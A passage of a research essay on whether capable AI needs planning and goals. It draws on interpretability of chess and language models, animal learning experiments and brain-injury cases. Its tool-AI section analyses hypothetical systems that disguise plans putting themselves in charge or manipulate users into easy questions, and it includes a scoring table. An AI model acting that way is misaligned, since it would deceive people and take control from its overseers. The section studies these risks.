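Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero cut the odds of the right move by a factor of at least 4.5. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

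This shows that the network looks ahead along one line of play. It doesn't show planning, which requires comparing lines, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for that. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for it using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network was about equally likely to play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as we would expect if it compared the two lines.

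Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit of what his probes could detect. The seventh move is only the player's fourth, which is a short horizon compared with a chess engine's search. The network also relied on different components for different patterns of moves, and for positions with and without a forced checkmate. Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way. His results suggest that the difference may not be sharp, because a pattern that applies equally well to moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5 is something like a step in a search.

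### Right moves that the network doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where Leela, a network that looks ahead, does not play the move its look-ahead favours. They passed the activations after each of Leela's 15 layers through the network's output stage to see what it would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first partway through the layers but not in the final output.

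They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead was working, since a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles the network solved. Nearly half the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and most of the solutions involve sacrificing a piece, but in 68 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

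Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They changed the activations after one of these layers so that the network put less weight on limiting the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Their measures of safety come from an old version of Stockfish, so they may not match the network's exact preference.

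Leela's network learns to imitate the moves its tree search favours. In these puzzles, that search would have given the right move 93 per cent of its weight on average, so a faulty training objective doesn't explain the failures. Similar positions were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that usually helps.

So a network can compute a good plan and not follow it. Someone who predicted the network's moves from its look-ahead would be wrong in all 8,648 positions. And a bad move doesn't show that the network failed to find a good one.

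### Planning done in advance

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* seems to offer the clearest case of skill without planning, although its network, like the one Miłosz and colleagues used, benefited from a great deal of planning before it played a game.

The training data came from ten million human games. Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, and produced 15.3 billion evaluations. The searches would have taken about 24 years on one processor. The network learned to predict these evaluations and plays the legal move it scores highest.

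| System | Search when playing | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's evaluations | No | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% |

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. The network learned something general about what Stockfish's search would find.

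Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may also have learned to look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. The version of Leela they studied learned from a planner too, because its training games came from an earlier network that used tree search. The Sokoban network is the only one of the three that didn't learn from a planner.

Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. If planning means comparing predicted results before acting, the definition should exclude the network unless it makes such comparisons itself. But even a perfect imitation would not disprove the weaker claim that somebody or something must have planned first.

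The weaker claim matters for tasks more open-ended than chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* notes that this method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to produce a network much better than that source. No equivalent of Stockfish exists for a task like running a company. AlphaZero's method needs no stronger teacher because the search and the network improve each other, but the search needs a model of the game.

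In overwhelmingly winning positions, the copy sometimes switched between different ways of winning, and could end up with a draw or even a loss. Stockfish's evaluations gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100 per cent, however many moves it took, and the network had no record of its own earlier choices. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the winning moves. The weakness was partly due to the scoring, but it also shows how commitment to a plan, in Bratman's sense, can help even when a player judges each position well.

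### Rhymes and later words

A language model produces text one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku looks further ahead than the next token. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers broke down the network's activity into features, which are patterns of activation that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with the feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with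 the first line.

The model had therefore chosen a word to end the line and composed the line to reach it. That it had two candidate words suggests some comparison between them, but the planning covered only one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Earlier work suggested that this kind of preparation was less important. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that information about later words can appear in a network for two reasons. The network might compute something now because it will be useful later, or what it computes for the next word might happen to help with later ones too.

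To tell these explanations apart, they trained models myopically. In ordinary training, an error on a later word can change what the network computes at an earlier one. They blocked that influence, so training adjusted the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. On an artificial task designed to reward preparation, ordinary training clearly outperformed myopic training. On natural language, the results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, though preparation increased with model size.

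The two studies are compatible. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much more powerful than the models in the earlier study, and choosing the last word first is more useful for rhymes than for most sentences, which don't depend so heavily on how they end.

Reasoning models can compare options in the long passages of text they write before they answer. Researchers therefore have to measure two horizons: how far the written reasoning looks ahead, and how far the network looks ahead when it produces a single token. Sandmann and colleagues describe the network in such a model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains the network to reproduce the successful chains. Leela's network learns from its tree search in a similar way, so reasoning models might also turn explicit planning into faster habits.

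### Good directions from a bad map

There is also evidence that networks can perform well without even an accurate consequence model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Given a start and a destination, the networks almost always produced a valid route.

The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the directions implied. It contained many streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. They also forced the networks to make a detour at about one turn in a hundred. For a network trained on the shortest journeys, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to roughly two-thirds. Networks trained on random wanderings were less affected, presumably because their training data included journeys that left the sensible route.

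A system can give correct directions from an inaccurate map, as the network of five junctions shows. Suppose the system only has to direct drivers from A to E. It will always be right if it returns A–C–D–E, even if its map leaves out junction B. The map could also contain an imaginary 20-minute road from A to E, because the system would never recommend that road. These errors don't matter until roadworks close the road from A to C and send a driver to B.

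A narrow task therefore tests only the parts of a model that affect the right answers. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it applies to systems that succeed at a very wide range of goals. Zhu (2026) similarly says in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model need only capture what is useful for the predictions and decisions at hand. This is sensible engineering advice, but it means that a model's accuracy on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to how it will do on another.

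In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in physics. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formula they found was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed with the sample of data. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the law that explains them.

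These studies count against the claim that good performance always requires an accurate world model, but they don't show that a network could do without one if it had to handle detours every day. The taxi networks fail at roughly the point where people who think capability requires a world model say a task becomes hard.

### From a plan to a goal

Finding planning inside a network is much easier than ruling it out. A probe may fail because the network doesn't plan, or because it stores its plans in a form that the probe can't read. Interventions help show that a network uses what a probe has found, but researchers first have to guess what to look for. That is manageable in Sokoban, where a plan is a path across a grid, but it would be much harder for a model writing a business plan, because nobody knows what form the plan would take in its activations.

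Interpretability research also reveals more about how a network reaches a target than about why it aims for that target. Jenner and colleagues mention a worry about learned optimisation, in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They suggest studying the risks on a small scale in networks like Leela's. That work requires both finding the search and identifying its objective, but the tests of look-ahead don't address the objective.

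In the rhyme experiment, the target was easy to replace. When the researchers edited the model's activations to replace "rabbit" with "green", the model wrote a line that led to "green". This fits Christiano's argument that a system may be good at reaching a target without wanting that target in particular. The target "rabbit" explains how the model wrote one line, and there is no reason to think it remained a target after that.

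The Sokoban network is a better candidate for having a goal, at least in the behaviourist sense. It finishes levels from a huge range of starting positions. When Bush and colleagues steered it off its normal route and onto a longer one, it usually still reached the end. But its designers rewarded it for finishing levels, and in training the same behaviour also put boxes on targets and earned points. Researchers would need levels where these three outcomes conflict to find out which one the network pursues.

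Even then, researchers would learn only what the network pursues in Sokoban. The goals that worry Soares and Yudkowsky would persist when the task changed or when people tried to interfere. Researchers have very little opportunity to look for such goals in a network that can only output moves around a grid.

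## Experiments on animals and people

Psychologists have long had to infer what an animal knows and wants from its behaviour. They change one thing it might know or want and see whether its behaviour changes. Some of these experiments separate having a consequence model from using it. Studies of brain injury also suggest that people can still be able to reason after losing the tendency to start things.

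### Learning a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learning strengthened connections between situations and responses. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they liked to compare this to a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought rats also learned the layout of a maze.

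Tolman and Honzik tested this in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). Every day for 17 days, they put hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions and counted their wrong turns. Rats that found food at the end of the maze every day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found any improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days and then found it every day after that.

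The graph in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows this third group's errors falling from roughly seven per run to roughly three on day 12, after a single rewarded run. Rats that had found food from the start made about the same number of errors. The third group can't have learned which way to turn at 14 junctions from one meal, so they must have already learned much of the maze without showing it.

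The experiment is weaker evidence that learning needs no reward at all, because the experimenters removed each rat from the maze when it reached the end, which the rat may well have liked, and even the rats that never found food improved a little. But neither point explains why one meal made such a difference. Before that meal, the rats had information about the maze that they were hardly using.

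That information needn't have been a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* discusses evidence that the way rats explore a maze affects what they learn. In an early study by Karn and Munn, some rats explored a maze for five days, with each trial ending when they reached the place where food would later appear. Other groups only got used to confinement. These differences significantly affected how the rats learned once there was food.

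One explanation is that rats store a successor representation, which records the places they tend to reach from each starting point, given how they usually move. Suppose a rat has learned that it usually reaches the end box much sooner after turning left at the first junction than after turning right. When food appears in the box, the rat can prefer the left turn without tracing the route junction by junction. It has a limited consequence model and hardly needs to search it.

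Tolman's evidence for a fuller map has held up less well. In his 1946 sunburst maze, rats that had learned a roundabout route to food found it blocked and had to choose among many paths fanning out. The most popular path led roughly towards the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves) pooled the later research and found that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take shortcuts. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that reading Tolman's maps through later psychology badly distorts what he meant.

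### Spoiling the food

A rat that runs straight to food may be following a habit or acting on what it expects to find. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested for the difference in three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type that came regardless of whether they pressed.
2. The researchers gave one group of rats an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food.
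3. They let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

The experimenters created the aversion by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so the rats associated the food with illness. In the final stage, the rats that had come to dislike the food from the lever pressed the lever less than the control group did.

The control group is important because illness alone might make a rat less active. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that the two groups should differ only if the rats know which food the lever produces. Withholding the food also matters, because otherwise the rats could have learned that pressing the lever now brought them something disgusting. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two aversions were about equally strong.

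The rats had to combine what they knew about the lever with a separately learned change in the food's value. This is about the simplest planning possible, since the plan is one action long.

Even the rats that disliked the lever food still pressed the lever sometimes. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson later recalled that he and Adams had suspected this remaining pressing was habitual. Adams found stronger evidence of habits in 1982, when spoiling the food made rats press less if they had earned 100 pellets but made no clear difference if they had earned 500.

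Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats form habits when they don't experience a link between how fast they press a lever and how much food they get, rather than because of the amount of practice itself. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. Habits can also form after little practice if pressing faster brings little extra food. On this account, the same movement can be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another.

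Klossek and colleagues (2011) found something similar in preschool children who performed simple actions to see video clips. Some children practised choosing between two actions that led to different clips, while others practised one action at a time. Both groups practised each action the same number of times. The researchers then showed the children one of the clips until it became boring. Children who had practised choosing now preferred the action that led to the other clip, while the rest chose both actions equally often.

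Overtraining produces habits less reliably in adults. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to make people ignore an outcome's value by giving them more practice.

### Tasting the food again

A rat may act on an outdated value even when it is not acting out of habit. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sucrose solution. The illness did not change how much they pressed a lever for sucrose until they had tasted it again. According to the theory of incentive learning, the rats had to discover through experience that they now disliked it.

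Robert Rescorla found the opposite. He trained rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the rewards with illness. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that reward, without tasting the reward again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the explanation was how close each action was to the reward. In their earlier experiments, rats had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the sucrose, but Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. They therefore trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats had a single session in which this sequence earned sucrose. Half received the lithium injection immediately afterwards, and the rest received it six hours later, too late to make them averse to the sucrose.

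During that session, both groups had performed each action about six times a minute. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had received the immediate injection performed the second action less than the others, but they performed the first just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced how often they performed the first action but did not affect the second.

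Balleine and colleagues conclude that the expectation of food influences the last action fairly automatically, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting it. A rat that knows how to get sucrose and has been ill after drinking it can therefore still take the first step towards getting more. Improving its knowledge of the lever and chain wouldn't help, because the problem is the value it places on the sucrose.

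### Belief and desire

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used this kind of evidence to propose two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must depend on a belief about what it causes and on a desire for that result, and the belief and desire must combine rationally to produce the action. This resembles Davidson's philosophical definition of action, although Davidson denied that animals without language have beliefs.

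While devaluation tests the desire, researchers can test the belief by changing what the action causes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard method, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts to get the same food whether or not it presses. If it presses less, it has noticed that pressing no longer makes a difference.

In rats, responding to a change in a food's value and responding to a change in what an action causes depend on partly different brain connections. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* tested both abilities in the same rats while inhibiting connections between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. Inhibiting the connections in either direction impaired the rats' response to a change in the food's value, but only the connections from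 the thalamus to the cortex were needed to respond to a change in what the action caused.

In people, researchers can also check separately whether someone has the relevant knowledge. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task for people with psychosis in which tilting a vending machine left or right delivers different items. Participants must correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt delivers which item. The researchers then tell them that one item has lost value and let them tilt the machine without seeing the results. Some participants showed impaired goal-directed action. Someone who answers the questions correctly but then shows no preference for the more valuable item knows how to get it but isn't using that knowledge to choose.

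Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the test for belief. Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away when they approached and towards them when they retreated. The chicks kept chasing it and got the food only about 30 per cent of the time. The sight of the bowl seems to have drawn them towards it, regardless of what approaching it achieved.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that getting food 30 per cent of the time might sustain a belief that approaching the bowl worked. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied by citing the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food. Researchers then withheld the food on any trial when the pigeon pecked at the signal.

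The pigeon pecked, got no food and gradually stopped. When it didn't peck, it got food, so the signal predicted food again and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, not brought the pecking back.

Allen and Bekoff also pointed out that nobody can test a single belief in isolation. If an animal's behaviour doesn't change, the researcher may have altered the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, noting that making hungry rats thirsty doesn't change how hard they work for sucrose unless they have previously tasted it while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the behaviour had no goal. But Heyes and Dickinson thought there must be some conditions under which we would give up an explanation in terms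 of beliefs and desires. Otherwise, we could apply it to a sunflower turning towards the sun.

A further objection was that a mental state, such as a bee's map of its surroundings, might guide behaviour without this kind of reasoning. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell such behaviour apart from a mindless reaction. Evolution makes both look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so researchers have to test the behaviour in abnormal ones. This demand for evidence is fair, but it means that an animal may have goals that no one has found a way to demonstrate.

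### Two ways to make the same choice

Devaluation tests classify actions as habitual or goal-directed, but a single choice may be a mixture of both. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game to measure that mixture.

In each round, the player chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and for B the chances are reversed. The player then chooses between two more symbols on that screen. Each of these has its own chance of paying out, which changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

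Suppose all four symbols on the two screens currently seem to pay out half the time. The player chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, picks a symbol and wins. A model-free chooser becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A was followed by a win. A model-based chooser instead raises the estimate for the winning blue symbol, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.75, and uses this to work out the chance of winning after each first choice:

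$$A:\ 0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.75=0.575$$

$$B:\ 0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.75=0.675$$

The model-based chooser therefore switches to B, since B is the better way to reach the blue screen. More generally, the two kinds of chooser respond differently after an unlikely transition:

| After choosing A | Model-free chooser | Model-based chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Likely screen, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
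| Likely screen, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Unlikely screen, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Unlikely screen, no win | Less likely | More likely |

The 17 participants showed signs of both patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's choices to score them from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). The median score was about 0.39.

Later researchers disputed how to interpret these scores. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a player can look model-based without calculating anything, by following a fixed rule such as "after a win on the blue screen, choose B". Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that planning earned little or no extra money in the original game, so people had little reason to plan.

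Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) made the opposite criticism in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*. When they explained the rules more thoroughly, using a story, people's choices looked almost entirely model-based. They argued that some players in earlier experiments had seemed model-free because they planned with a mistaken idea of how the game worked. The scores can therefore overstate planning in people who have learned a clever rule and understate it in people who misunderstood the instructions. The devaluation experiments are better evidence that goal-directed and habitual control are distinct.

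### Do experts look further ahead?

The game requires players to think only two choices ahead. Chess lets players look much further ahead, and the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot used it to study what makes experts better. In work first published in 1946 and later translated as *Thought and Choice in Chess*, he asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. Grandmasters found better moves than weaker players, but they did not search much deeper or consider many more possibilities.

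Chess masters seemed to see more in a position from the start. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let players look at a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could then put about 16 pieces back correctly, and a beginner about four. The master's advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random, so it came from familiarity with chess positions.

Chess skill is related to planning. In *Adaptive Expert Decision Making* (2004), Campitelli and Gobet used harder positions than De Groot had and found that more skilled players searched deeper. De Groot may have missed this difference because his weaker players were still strong enough to look several moves ahead, and because people don't always say everything they consider.

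*Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game that still rewards looking ahead. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a model of the decision process to each person's moves. The model searches possible sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions by features such as three pieces in a row, and drops unpromising sequences. It also sometimes leaves out a feature, just as people sometimes overlook one.

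Estimated planning depth increased as people practised in the laboratory, and it was greater among stronger players in a very large set of games played on mobile phones. Stronger players also overlooked fewer features. The researchers used a model to infer depth from the moves, so the estimates depend on the model being roughly right, but the model also predicted how long people took and where they looked.

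These results are compatible with de Groot's, because a player can improve either by seeing more in a position or by searching further from it, and chess has a very large number of patterns that people can learn to recognize. At least among strong players, the more skilled player doesn't always search deeper, but none of these studies found expert play without any search.

### Ability without initiative

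People with auto-activation deficit, a rare result of brain injury, can think and act when someone prompts them but start very little on their own. Laplane and colleagues (1984) described three cases in *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia*. The damage, which in one case followed a wasp sting, was on both sides of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select and motivate actions.

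The patients had few or no problems with movement. When left alone, they were very inactive, except that two of them had repetitive activities that resembled compulsions, such as counting. The inactivity went away when someone stimulated them. Laplane and colleagues judged the patients' intellectual function to be normal and described the problem as a loss of the ability to activate one's own mind.

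*Disconnecting Force from Money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) later investigated what was missing by comparing 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as the researchers asked. In another, the amount of money at stake varied, and squeezing harder won them more of it.

The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the comparison group, so they could produce the effort. Their skin also responded to the different sums of money, which suggests that they registered and valued the reward. But unlike the people with Parkinson's disease, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums.

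Damage to the basal ganglia doesn't always have this effect. Bhatia and Marsden (1994) reviewed 240 cases in *The Behavioural and Motor Consequences of Focal Lesions of the Basal Ganglia in Man* and found abulia, a broader term for loss of initiative, in about 13 per cent. The lesions also vary in size and position, so it is hard to say which part of the damage causes the loss of initiative.

A few cases are enough to refute the claim that anyone who can reason well on request must also take the initiative. They provide much less evidence about long tasks. An examiner who sets a problem supplies the goal, decides when to start and can prompt the patient to continue. Such patients struggle to run a household or a business, where they have to do all this for themselves.

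The patients had also acquired their abilities before they were injured, over years of pursuing their own projects. Their cases therefore don't show whether someone who had never taken the initiative would have learned to reason as well as they did.

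## Systems designed to plan or predict without pursuing goals

Patients with auto-activation deficit can work through a problem once someone else has set it. Several proposals in AI aim for a similar division of labour, in which a system supplies predictions or plans and people supply the goals. The simplest is to prevent the system from acting.

### Tool AI and how it scores a plan

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes him at length. Like the route planner, Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool, and described it as following two instructions:

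1. Calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and which other actions would score well.

An agent follows the same first instruction, but its second is to execute the action. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps, as they can in most software. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because nothing in it maximises the effect of what it displays.

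An oracle is a similar system that only answers questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an oracle as Gwern describes it has a goal of its own, such as answering correctly. Gwern repeats Nick Bostrom's worry that this goal could be dangerous, because the oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky, as he later did to Ngo, that such a tool still needs a criterion for choosing which plans to show. Google Maps can use travel time because drivers care mostly about that and can see where a route goes. Someone who asks how to end a civil war can't specify a good outcome with a single parameter or check the plan at a glance.

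Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan makes efficient use of the user's resources, and the tool itself is one of them. If the tool is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this indirectly, without stating it, for instance by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

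One commenter saw no reason for the tool to disguise its plans, since a disguised plan would be less effective. Asked how to cure cancer, the tool might openly answer that people should remove its restrictions and tell it to cure cancer. The reply assumed that the tool looks for the plan most likely to succeed if people implement it, and that each plan includes its own description. If people start on a plan that openly gives the tool power, someone will notice and stop it. If the description promises only pleasant things, nobody will object until it is too late. The second plan scores higher, so the tool displays it without any intent to deceive.

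The disagreement depends on what the score covers. Suppose an ordinary plan for curing a disease works 60 per cent of the time. A plan that puts the tool in charge would work 90 per cent of the time if nobody interfered, but people who knew what it involved would stop it in four cases out of five. People would adopt the ordinary plan nine times in ten. They would adopt the plan that puts the tool in charge just as often if it were disguised, but only one time in ten if it were presented openly.

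| What the score measures | Ordinary plan | Tool in charge, described openly | Tool in charge, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success if people carry the plan out to the end | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Success if people start on the plan | 60% | 18% | 90% |
| Success if the tool displays the plan | 54% | 2% | 81% |

The disguise does not raise the first score. Karnofsky's tool works this way, because it writes its summary only after choosing the action. The reply to the commenter assumes the second score. The third is even worse, because it also rewards the tool for persuading people. The argument that a tool will mislead its users therefore applies only to tools that score their own descriptions, and programmers can avoid building those.

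Armstrong's main point still holds, since putting the tool in charge ranks first under all three scores. But it can rank first only if the tool's search includes such plans. Google Maps can't recommend giving itself more power, because it searches only through routes. One commenter said that he gave it a safely limited goal every time he used it. Another replied that Google had narrowed the search by hand, and that navigation software had still sent drivers off cliffs and across airport tarmac. Narrowing the search is much harder for a tool that has to find a new cure for cancer, because a search wide enough to include ideas nobody has had may also include putting the tool in charge.

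Separating the summary from the score doesn't make the summary good. Gwern cites Armstrong's warning that the summary might leave out the one drawback people would care about. Users also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

### Speed and intelligence

Another commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small step seemed like a good idea. Gwern's essay argues that nobody will, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

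The first is economic. If a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the algorithm and one for the person who checks it, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only halve the time. Human involvement may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. People also mostly want results, such as reaching a destination, rather than advice, such as excellent directions to it.

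This prediction has held up well. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general agents that act autonomously across almost all the tasks people do. However, this is evidence of what people want to buy and build, and it would be equally true if tools were as clever as agents but slower to use. Speed also carries risks, as Gwern's example of the trading firm Knight Capital illustrates. Because few people were involved in each decision, it was hard to work out what had gone wrong and step in before the losses mounted.

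Only the second of Gwern's two reasons, that agents will be more intelligent, supports the claim that capability needs agency. A system learns more from the same resources if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and what experiments to run. In a simpler case that statisticians already know, a trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need.

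The essay also gives what Gwern calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act, so it can't do worse. This assumes that the agent learns when acting is pointless and that it gains more from exploring than it loses. Even then, the proof doesn't show that agents are more intelligent, and Gwern grants that someone could accept it and think agents and tools equally intelligent.

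Gwern's list of useful choices ranges from attention mechanisms inside the network, which let it concentrate on part of its input, to choosing training examples, designing new networks and experimenting on the world. The choices inside the network have been very useful. Attention became the basis of modern language models, and reasoning models do better on hard problems by computing for longer. But under most of the definitions discussed earlier, neither counts as agency, since a network can, for example, attend to one word rather than another without trying to bring anything about.

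The case for acting on the world is weaker. Language models got most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, without running experiments of their own. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after this kind of training. This poses a problem for both sides, because passive prediction went further than the essay's argument would suggest, but it also taught the model to imitate agents. Bengio and colleagues give protein-structure prediction as an example of scientific progress without agentic AI. The training data came from structures that people had determined in laboratories, so others had already done much of the work, as they had for the chess network that learned from Stockfish.

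Systems that run their own experiments now exist. Sakana AI says that its AI Scientist takes a broad research direction, generates ideas, reads the literature, uses a tree search to program and run experiments, and writes the paper. The system is a good example of what Gwern predicted, but a fair test of the second claim would compare it with a predictor of similar quality whose experiments people chose and ran.

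### A system that explains and predicts

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an attempt to get the benefits of choosing experiments without building an agent. Both of its components work with probabilities.

The first is a world model, which takes in observations and generates theories about what causes what. It weights each theory by how well it fits the observations and how simple it is, halving the initial weight for every extra bit that it takes to write the theory down. The second is an inference machine. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y by averaging over the theories T that could explain the data D:

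$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

If two theories explain the data equally well, and a proposed drug is harmless under one but has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm under the other, the system should report a 10 per cent chance of harm. Many ordinary training methods would let a network settle on either theory, including the one under which the drug is harmless.

In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues would train it partly on artificial cases generated by the world model. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network trained on a huge number of games. The design also treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as a possible explanation for it, so the system can learn from what people write without taking on their mistakes or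 their aims.

The design restricts two of the three pillars of agency, affordances and goal-directedness. The system outputs only a probability, and each properly posed question has a single correct one, so the system has nothing to choose. Training adjusts its parameters to fit a fixed set of data and never rewards it for changing the world. It also starts afresh with each question, with no memory for carrying a project from one to the next.

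### Choosing an experiment

Suppose a gardener's only lemon tree is losing its leaves, and a Scientist AI considers a fungus and salt in the soil equally probable causes. It also predicts what would happen if the gardener applied a fungicide, replaced the soil, or dug up the tree and cut open its roots. The last experiment would kill the tree but settle the question.

The expected information from an experiment is the uncertainty about its outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which theory was true. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The fungicide has an even chance of working overall, so its outcome is uncertain by 1 bit. Someone who knew the cause would be 90 per cent sure of the outcome, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the experiment is expected to yield 0.53 bits.

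| Experiment | Tree recovers if it is fungus | Tree recovers if it is salt | Expected information | Overall chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungicide | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 50% |
| Fresh soil | 60% | 80% | 0.03 bits | 70% |
| Cutting open the roots | 0% | 0% | 1 bit | 0% |

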